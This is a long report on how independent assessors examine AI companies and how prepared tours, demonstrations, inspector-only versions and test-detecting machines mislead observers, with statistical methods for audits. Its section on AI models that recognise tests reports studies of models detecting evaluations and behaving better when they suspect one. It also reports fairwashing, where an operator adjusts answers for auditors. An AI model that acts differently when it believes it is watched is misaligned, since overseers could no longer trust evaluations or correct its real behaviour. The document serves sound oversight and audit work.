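METR had deep access to Anthropic in an earlier project, in which it reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely have to take the result on trust.

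METR also used this access to check Anthropic's view of its risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this partial disagreement, and that is better evidence of independence than a pledge would be.

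### How much access is enough

Critics of the OpenAI agreements object mainly that the company controls what its examiners see. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and the staff they may interview. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls watching outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

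A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies refused, the commenter would consider requiring them by law to do so after serious enough incidents.

OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. It also has reasons to limit them. Companies fear that an assessor could take secrets to a rival, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic adds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors. These fears are reasonable. METR disclosed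 in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

But fear of leaks is a better reason to control devices and copies than to keep the list of questions narrow. In another pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. They saw internal code and documents, but on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The company also had both researchers accompanied on site. Escorts are good security, but they make it harder for staff to talk to an assessor in private.

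Employee-level access matters most when an assessor finds something unexpected. An employee can usually open another file or ask a colleague, while an assessor with a fixed scope has to negotiate for more access. At OpenAI in August, the investigators got their best evidence only because the company agreed to two more visits. A less willing company could have ended access after the original two days, and the public report would have relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

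The assessors make fairly modest claims for the pilots. METR writes that its four-company exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability", although it calls the Hugging Face investigation an excellent precedent. In October it argued that assessors who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Apollo plans to publish the questions it could not assess at OpenAI along with its conclusions. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who criticised the narrow scope of METR's agreement, thinks the pilots are a reasonable first step. The pilots can uncover faults within the agreed scope, but finding none would reveal little about the parts of the company that nobody examined.

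### The October dismissals

Embedded assessors depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), a spokesperson said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures.

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

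Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a letter in which the three researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI disputes their account. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

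Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence of a serious leak that it can't publish without revealing more secrets or violating someone's privacy. The researchers can hardly rebut an accusation that OpenAI has not spelled out.

Whoever is right, the dispute can make other staff less open with outside examiners. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he has a stake in the dispute. Still, an engineer who has seen a colleague lose his job after months of working with METR has good reason to say less in the next interview.

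A written rule on what staff may share would protect both sides. Anthropic's rule comes close, because an employee can check a document against a short list of exceptions. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule and let staff ask for a quick written ruling in doubtful cases. Assessors should also stay in touch with the people they interview and be free to ask the company why any of them left.

### Who pays, and how small assessors are

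METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free computing. METR has disclosed that the free computing and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

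Anthropic pays its other embedded assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. They announced the partnership in September, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day of the announcement with minimum conditions for independence. One condition was that assessors have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. Accenture seems to fail it, because it also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses.

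METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the companies it examines have thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Posting six people at Anthropic takes up more than a tenth of METR's staff.

The difference in size affects the terms that assessors accept. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days before the model's release and narrowed its work to fit, but it received only four. A voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

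California's governor recently signed one bill that creates a framework for independent verification organisations and another that sets up a state register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress also provides for independent verification organisations. The policy nonprofit Fathom, which proposed such organisations and helped draft the federal bill, wants the government to license them. Its chief executive warns that assessors who depend on AI companies for revenue might otherwise start approving whatever they see. Anthropic thinks funding for assessors should eventually come from pooled or government sources, although for now it is paying Accenture itself.

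## How prepared tours, demonstrations and interfaces mislead observers

An assessor can have a desk in the operator's building and still see only what somebody has prepared. This happens through five main kinds of scripted channel. Some operators set them up to deceive, others to protect people, keep data private or compare products fairly. An observer who sees only what the channel shows often can't tell which of these purposes it serves.

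| Form | What the observer sees | What is missing | What tends to give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged visit | A tidy place and people who don't complain | Rooms off the route, and people the hosts moved out beforehand | Conditions that are better than they are outside the gate |
| Demonstration on chosen cases | The system getting things right | Failed attempts, and cases nobody chose | Rehearsal records, or the people who were there |
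| Separate version for inspectors | A product that behaves well, or seems not to work at all | The version that ordinary users have | An ordinary user who gets a different result |
| Prepared answer | A briefing, form, data portal or chatbot reply | Whatever the operator left out or never recorded | Another record that mentions the missing item |
| System that recognises a test | Good results under test conditions | Behaviour in ordinary use | Measurements taken in ordinary use |

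### A staged visit: Theresienstadt, 1944

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in occupied Czechoslovakia where Nazi Germany held deported Jews, many of whom it later sent to Auschwitz. *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026), by a historian at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reconstructs the organisation's visit from its archives. The ICRC first asked for access in September 1942. The German authorities postponed the visit five times before approving it on 19 June 1944, and the delegate arrived four days later.

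The SS used the delay to prepare the town. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, it made prisoners mend the streets, plant roses in the main square and fit out shops, a café and a school where nobody ever taught a lesson. It also made the town less crowded by deporting 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Theresienstadt*.

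The delegate, Maurice Rossel, was a doctor with about three months' experience in the field, nearly all of it in prisoner-of-war camps alongside a senior colleague. Nazi officials escorted him throughout. Palmieri writes that he could speak only to Paul Eppstein, the head of the town's Jewish council, whom the SS had made to pose as its mayor. According to the Czech account, the visitors, who included two Danish officials, could also talk to Danish prisoners. In both accounts, Rossel could not speak to the other inhabitants, and Eppstein had to present manipulated figures on deaths and food rations.

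Rossel followed the procedure he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps. He described housing, medical care, food and other conditions under separate headings, and found them acceptable. Most of what he wrote about the buildings and meals probably matched what he had seen, but the report was still false because the procedure depended on things that were missing at Theresienstadt.

The ICRC announced its visits in advance, which gave any commandant time to tidy up, so delegates relied on private interviews with prisoners to learn what the camp was like on other days. Its visits were also suited to camps where people stayed, such as those for captured soldiers, where a description of the beds and food covers much of what matters. At Theresienstadt the important question was where people went next, and Rossel reported that the authorities did not normally send anyone on from there. That autumn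 the SS deported more than 18,000 of the camp's prisoners to Auschwitz.

There were signs that something was wrong. The inhabitants looked well fed, although Rossel knew from other camps that the Allied blockade had made conditions worse. He also noticed food that people couldn't get in Prague. Eppstein had a bruise under one eye. In one of Rossel's 38 photographs, many of the listeners at a concert on the main square have turned away from the band to look at the visitors.

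Palmieri thinks that Rossel saw through the deception and hinted at it in the report, for instance by repeatedly expressing astonishment. But in a 1979 interview, transcribed in USHMM's *Shoah Outtake with Maurice Rossel*, Rossel stood by the report. He said he had known that the visit was arranged but not that it was a farce, and that he believed he had seen a camp for rich and privileged Jews. His memory was poor by then (he recalled a visit of two or three hours, when it had lasted about eight), so the interview doesn't settle the matter. Palmieri's reading seems generous, but even if it is right, it doesn't excuse the report, because doubts that a historian has to search for so closely could not have warned anyone in 1944.

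Rossel also faulted the prisoners because nobody had winked at him or slipped him a note. Five weeks before his visit, they had seen the SS deport thousands of their neighbours. An observer can learn almost nothing from the silence of people under guard, but Rossel took it as a sign of privilege. In a plainer report, he would have stated that he had spoken to hardly anyone, that his hosts had chosen the route, and that he did not know what was behind the other doors.

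### Demonstrations on chosen cases

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself through Californian streets, and stated in a caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The company's director of Autopilot software, who had helped make the video, described its production in sworn testimony that Reuters reported in January 2023. He said the team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, drivers had taken over during test runs, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He also said the aim had been to show what was possible rather than what customers could buy at the time.

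A viewer who sees one successful run can't tell how many others failed. Suppose a system completes a route without help 30% of the time. A team that makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of at least one clean run (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), and the recording of that run would look the same as one from a system that never fails. An observer at a demonstration therefore needs to know who picked the case and how many attempts came before it, and should bring a few cases of their own.

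A guided tour of software is a milder version of the same thing. Australia's Robodebt scheme was shown in two such tours in January 2017. To find overpaid benefits, the scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported no work. The government demanded money back unless they could prove otherwise.

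*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Australian National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation into officials connected with Robodebt, describes both tours. On 6 January, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, walked staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government bodies, through the online platform. The department told them that its method for raising debts had not changed and that it had only automated the calculation.

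On 18 January it gave a similar tour to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. A briefing note written the next day said that senior staff there were "comfortable that the current process is lawful and clear". Staff could judge from the screens whether the process was clear, but not whether it was lawful. One official later testified that an encouraging legal opinion had also reached the department informally by then. But the department had held written advice since 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

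A tour of the platform also could not show how often the debts were wrong, though Human Services already had pilot results that gave some indication. The Royal Commission that later examined the scheme, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, concluded from the pilot that about 60% of the planned checks could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

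### A separate version for inspectors

In December 2014 Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. Erich England, a city inspector, tried to hail rides to build a case against the company. He could see cars on the map in his app, but the drivers who accepted his requests soon cancelled.

The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball on accounts it believed belonged to officials. Their version of the app could show cars that did not exist, and the company could make sure that no real driver picked them up. Portland's transport bureau then investigated and found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts and refused 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers within two weeks.

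The service seemed to exist, but it didn't work for England. Any single cancellation had an innocent explanation, since drivers sometimes cancel on everybody. He couldn't see the service as ordinary passengers did. Someone standing next to him, with an account the company had no reason to suspect, would probably have got a car. Current and former Uber employees exposed the tool more than two years later.

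Uber defended the tool by saying that Greyball also kept out people who wanted to attack drivers and competitors who wanted to disrupt the service. This defense had some basis, since drivers in some countries had suffered violence. Shortly after the newspaper's report, Uber said it would stop using the tool against local regulators.

Meta has also shown the public a different version of an AI model from the one it released. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site had an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but not prominently. Users noticed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with far more emojis than the one they had downloaded. The released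 version later came 32nd in the same voting.

Voters had judged a product that nobody else could use, though Meta may not have intended to mislead anyone. LMArena said only that the company had interpreted its policy differently from what the site expected. Any assessor who works through an account or model copy supplied by the operator has the same problem, and must ask for evidence that it matches what the public or the company's staff use.

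### Prepared answers in the Robodebt inquiry

The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017 after receiving many complaints, and much of the inquiry relied on documents that the two departments chose. In the excerpts, the Royal Commission finds that the departments "acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office".

At the end of January the Ombudsman's staff sent Human Services an outline of their report and invited comments. An official there saw "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", because the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. A more senior colleague wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. In emails, the officials complained that the outline relied on incorrect press reports. An agency is entitled to correct mistakes about itself, but the Ombudsman had few independent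 facts to check the corrections against.

The department could also decide which papers mattered. Its list of items to send after a meeting on 3 February included "any legal advices that the department thinks would be useful". An investigator who accepts a request worded this way lets the operator decide what is relevant.

On 19 February the Ombudsman asked Social Services for any legal advice it had ever received on averaging. The department had two pieces. The first, from 2014, was unfavourable. The second was from January 2017, after the inquiry had begun, and answered an official who had asked whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer said yes, but only in general terms and without knowing what information the department was using. The Royal Commission later found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

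The department's own lawyers said both pieces fell within the request. A draft reply on the morning of 23 February attached both, but the reply sent that afternoon contained only the favourable one. The reply looked complete to the Ombudsman's staff.

They noticed the gap the next day from a February 2015 ministerial briefing that Human Services had given them. It mentioned that Social Services had advised that the scheme would need a change in the law. They asked for that advice, and this time they got it. It came with an explanation, which the Royal Commission called "plainly false", that the plan had since been adjusted to meet the department's concerns. The department did not send the instructions on which the lawyers had based the 2014 advice, which would have shown that it concerned the same plan. An operator can therefore still mislead observers who obtain a missing document if it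 also writes the note that explains it.

The report the Ombudsman published in April 2017 left out questions about the scheme's legality that had appeared in the draft, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". Averaging continued until after the government's chief legal adviser rejected parts of the method in September 2019. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

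Deceit was only part of the explanation. In *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office said that the withheld documents had hampered its ability to judge whether the scheme was lawful. But Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman in 2017, testified that he had doubted the departments' legal position at the time, even without those documents, and should have referred the question to a tribunal.

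The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman by omitting the 2014 advice and giving the false explanation. It cleared her colleague Catherine Halbert, whom the Royal Commission had accused of much the same. The case will not go to prosecutors because Wilson's key admissions to the investigators can't be used in a criminal court. The two commissions had thousands of documents and still disagreed about who had meant to deceive, so an observer can hardly expect to know while an inquiry is under way.

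The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of all communications with the agency under investigation. It also recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. A law in force since February 2025 carries out two of the recommendations on the Ombudsman's powers, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*.

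### Data portals and chatbots

A data portal gives prepared answers on a larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualified researchers study data that is already public on the platform. Since October 2025, vetted researchers can also apply for internal data. Platforms typically provide the public data through an interface that answers a researcher's query with a table of posts or videos. If the interface fails to return a video, nothing in the table shows that it is missing.

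Entrena-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, checked TikTok's research interface for gaps by requesting the details of videos listed in viewing records that ordinary users had donated. The interface failed to supply details for one video in eight. The missing videos included advertisements and some of TikTok's own official videos, and the researchers could not explain why videos from certain accounts were missing. Someone who used only the interface could have published a study of "all" videos about an election without knowing that some were missing.

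Such gaps can be accidental. In 2021 Facebook discovered that a dataset it had given to researchers, supposedly covering all its American users, left out about half of them, those with no clear political leaning. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the figures did not match a report the company had published. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Losing the less political half of users is a severe error for studies of how misinformation spreads, and the researchers had used the data in good faith.

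The European Commission has begun to enforce the duty. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached it, because their burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The other two reasons were the misleading design of X's blue tick and the poor quality of its advertising archive. In response to the October findings, TikTok said the Act's transparency requirements conflict with EU privacy law. That objection has some merit for personal data, but it hardly explains why an official TikTok video would be missing.

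Chatbots are a newer source of prepared answers. An observer who asks a department's chatbot how the department handles refusals gets a fluent reply that may not match what the staff do. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, although the airline's policy excluded this. Nobody had scripted the false answer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him the difference. An observer should treat a chatbot's reply as evidence about the chatbot and look for the policy in the case files.

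### A machine that recognises the test: Volkswagen

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust almost entirely in the laboratory, where the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University instead fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads in the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that paid for the work, expected to show Europeans how clean American diesels were.

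The limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed the difference on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions on the road. Regulators then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 models without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency put emissions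 in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

The laboratory staff had done nothing wrong. Their instruments worked, and the cars really were that clean on the rollers. But a standard test is the same every time, so a machine can recognise it. A second measurement of the same car, in a setting the test did not cover, exposed Volkswagen. Even then, the admission came 16 months after the figures were published, since a company can always offer another explanation for a discrepancy. The BMW's results ruled out the road and the equipment as causes.

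### AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but large language models can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Tests often look artificial because the user has an implausible job, the files are suspiciously tidy, and an opportunity to misbehave appears at a convenient moment.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and human judges scored 0.92. AI companies have since replaced those models with more capable ones, so the figures describe an early stage of this ability.

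Research that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025 suggests that models able to tell tests from real use do not always behave the same in both. The researchers trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, and such behaviour became much rarer in tests. But the trained models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that recognising a possible test itself made covert behaviour less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model treating the situation as a test. That same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity connected with recognising tests.

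An assessor with black-box access sees only a well-behaved model. An assessor who can read the model's written reasoning may find a sentence questioning whether the situation is real, which is the most commonly reported sign that a model has detected a test. The absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that the model has not detected the test, because a model can respond to signs that a test is artificial without mentioning them.

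A model that suspects a test may simply follow its instructions more carefully, as a driver does beside a police car, so these findings do not show that models in general are hiding bad intentions. Some of the scenarios that drew suspicion were in fact absurd, and no real user would have been at risk. But when a model suspects a test, the assessor is not measuring how it behaves in a company's live systems.

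### Scripts with good reasons

Two laboratories could not compare cars without a fixed script. One might test on a cold morning and the other on a warm afternoon, and a manufacturer whose car failed could fairly blame the weather. Benchmarks likewise allow comparisons between AI models only if every model gets the same questions under the same conditions. A test on a closed track also lets an examiner see how a self-driving car reacts to a child running into the road, which would be too dangerous to try in traffic.

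Privacy and safety also justify some controls on what observers see and some advance notice of visits. A department may have to remove cases from a file because they would identify a patient, and a prison may escort visitors because an inmate has threatened them. Aid organisations in a war often tell the armed forces in advance where their convoys will go, so that nobody fires on them, but this also tells the forces when outsiders will be present.

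The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide in everyday driving than in official tests in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Much of the growth came from manufacturers making fuller use of tolerances that the test rules allowed. Buyers who relied on the official figures were badly misinformed, even though manufacturers had mostly stayed within the law. The EU has since introduced a more realistic laboratory test, and since September 2017 new models have also had to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides.

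Suppose two departments each make 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong, and each invites an observer to read the files. In one department, an official removes the 40 bad files. In the other, a privacy rule removes every case that contains medical records, which happens to include all 40 mistakes. Neither observer finds any errors. The official deserves to lose his job, while the second department has done nothing improper, but the observers know equally little, and if either reported that the decisions were sound, the report would be equally false.

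The honest department is better able to repair the damage. It can account for the files it removed and let a doctor bound by confidentiality read a random sample of the medical cases. The observer should draw that sample.

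## Testing whether observers see the real system

The table lists six checks for an observer who suspects a scripted channel, starting roughly with those that take the fewest resources.

| Check | What it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Draw cases at random | A complete register, and a draw the operator can't influence | Faults in cases missing from the register |
| Arrive unannounced | A standing right of entry, and staff free to travel | What happens on other days |
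| Use the ordinary channel | Accounts or applicants the operator can't recognise | Why the system gave a particular answer |
| Compare both channels | Several hundred similar cases in each | Whether a difference is deliberate |
| Match logs with outside evidence | Complaints, payment records, and people willing to talk | Harm that nobody recorded or reported |
| Verify the software in use | Access to the live machines, or a trusted reference copy | Whether the software treats people well |

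### Drawing cases at random

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 units of the same system, such as terminals in benefit offices, and 20 of them are faulty. If the operator chooses which units to show, it can show only the 980 sound ones. An observer could then examine all 980 without finding a fault.

A random draw takes that choice away. The chance that the first unit drawn is sound is 980 in 1,000. If it is, 979 sound units remain among 999, so the chance that the second is also sound is 979 in 999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that n draws find nothing:

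(980/1,000) × (979/999) × … × ((981 − n)/(1,001 − n))

With 138 draws the product is just under 0.05, so the observer has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty unit. In general, if K of N units are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A close approximation for the sample size that gives a 95% chance is n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) × (N − (K − 1)/2). Here it gives 137.8, which rounds up to 138.

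The number of units an observer must examine depends far more on how rare the fault is than on the size of the register, which hardly matters. If 2,000 units out of 100,000 are faulty, or 2%, examining 149 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one unit out of 1,000 is faulty, the observer would have to examine 950 for the same chance of finding it.

The calculation assumes that the register is complete. If the operator leaves 10 of the 20 faulty units off it, the observer's chance drops from 95% to 78%, and if it leaves off all 20, the chance is zero. An observer can compare the register with records kept for another purpose, such as equipment invoices.

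The operator should also hand over a fixed copy of the register before the draw, so that it can't delete awkward cases once it knows the selection. If it later can't produce a selected file, the observer should count that file as faulty, because otherwise the operator could pass an inspection by claiming to have lost files that show faults.

### What a clean run proves

When a review of n runs finds no mistakes, as with the refused ETIAS applications, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

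By the rule of three, an observer who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in those runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate may mean many failures, since 1% of the 1.4 million advances that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays in a year would be 14,000.

The rule holds only for conditions like those tested. If all 300 runs used applications in fluent English, they set no upper limit on the failure rate for applications in broken English. The runs must also be independent, and 300 small variations on one question may provide little more evidence than a single run. If a model recognises tests, the 1% limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

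Conditions also change after the test. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the data a system receives can shift and that users change their behaviour in response to its outputs. They want auditors to keep estimating the risk that a live system breaks its agreed limits, instead of relying on a result from before its launch. An observer who can't monitor a system all year could at least take a small random sample every month.

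### Voting machines

For years, election officials have used random samples to check voting machines, often in front of observers. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it.

If a candidate leads by ten percentage points, machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots for the wrong candidate to have won, because each switched vote changes the lead by two votes. If they had misread that many, 59 randomly chosen ballots would all match the machine records less than 5% of the time. With a lead of one point, officials would need about 600 matching ballots. The methods used in practice require slightly more because they allow for a few harmless mismatches.

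Colorado has run such election audits statewide since 2017. Officials roll ten-sided dice in public to get the starting number for the program that selects the ballots, so nobody can know the selection in advance. An observer can repeat the calculation at home and then check that officials take out the right ballots.

A random draw that outsiders can't check invites suspicion even if it is fair. After Venezuela's recall referendum of 2004, observers from the Carter Center and the Organization of American States watched an audit of paper slips from a sample of polling stations. The electoral council's own program had selected the sample, and two economists later argued that it wasn't random. The Carter Center analysed the program and the sample and disagreed. Selecting the stations by rolling dice in public would have prevented much of the argument.

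A paper ballot is useful because the voter has seen it and software can't alter it afterwards. Brazil's voting machines don't print a paper record of each vote, so its electoral courts test the machines. They pick some by lot shortly before an election, remove them from their polling stations, and have people enter known votes on election day while cameras record the test. The courts then compare each machine's total with the known votes.

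Critics of Brazil's voting machine test objected that malicious software might detect that no real voters were present. In 2022 Brazil tried a version in which real voters activated some of the test machines with their fingerprints. This made the test harder to detect, but it still checked only the selected machines and could not confirm anyone's actual vote.

### Arriving unannounced and using the front door

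Observers can randomly choose which days to visit as well as which cases to review. If an operator breaks the rules on one day in ten, an observer who visits on 29 random days has a 95% chance of being there on at least one of the days when it happens. Few observers can make 29 visits, so unannounced visits are better at detecting problems that are present most of the time, such as an overcrowded cell or employees who approve every recommendation without reading it.

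The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture notifies a government that it intends to visit the country, but may then enter any place of detention without warning. A similar rule would work for software. A council could tell an operator that it will inspect some system this year without saying which one or when.

An operator could switch software versions while an observer is signing in at reception. Observers should therefore collect some evidence before announcing the visit, for instance by sending queries through the ordinary channel that morning. Operators can fairly ask observers not to interrupt a live emergency service or see patients' records without preparation, but neither concern rules out a surprise request for a copy of yesterday's logs.

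Inspectors can't rely on an ordinary user account to see the real system if the operator can trace the account to them, as Portland's officials found with Uber's Greyball. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to AI models without contacting them during the audit, because contact could have changed how the services behaved.

Even on a public search page, an operator that learns what observers search for can remove what those searches would find. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public advertisement library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found in Japan. The deletions removed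 real scams, but the regulators would have found far more with different keywords.

Observers should vary their queries and spread them over time and across accounts. This is harder with a benefits service, where filing an invented claim could be fraud. A council could recruit real claimants who agree to share their letters, or ask a minister to authorise a few test claims known only to one or two senior officials.

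### Comparing the two channels

Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of the cases that the operator shows to observers and in 5% of ordinary cases. An observer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two rates are really equal. The number of cases to examine in each channel is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

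The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two error counts vary by chance. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 588, so the observer should plan for about 590 cases in each channel. On average, those cases would include about 12 errors in the operator's channel and 30 in the ordinary one.

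Small differences take many cases to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling a 2% error rate from a 3% one would take around 3,800 cases in each channel. An observer should also check that the cases are similar across channels, since an operator's examples may contain fewer errors simply because they come from an office with easier cases.

Sending the same case through both channels takes much less work. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, one mismatch is enough to show that the channels differ. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, would treat a single mismatch as a sign of manipulation. That seems too quick, because the operator may have updated one channel before the other. The observer should repeat the query in both channels and ask for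 the change log before accusing anyone.

### When the operator adjusts its answers

Fairwashing means making a biased system look fair to an auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with only one audit interface can't detect fairwashing if the operator adjusts the system's answers to meet the fairness threshold. The operator knows the questions and the threshold, so it can return a set of answers that passes, if one exists. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the operator can adjust those answers too.

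One proposed check is to compare the audit interface with a second source that the operator doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. In a simulation, a model trained to predict incomes gave women a favourable result only 0.24 times as often as men, well below a common legal threshold of 0.8. Changing 32% of the women's unfavourable results to favourable ones in the audit interface was enough to pass.

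The simulated users' pages did not state gender, so the researchers guessed it from first names and were right 94.2% of the time. The auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation when it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, and detection was practically certain with around 340.

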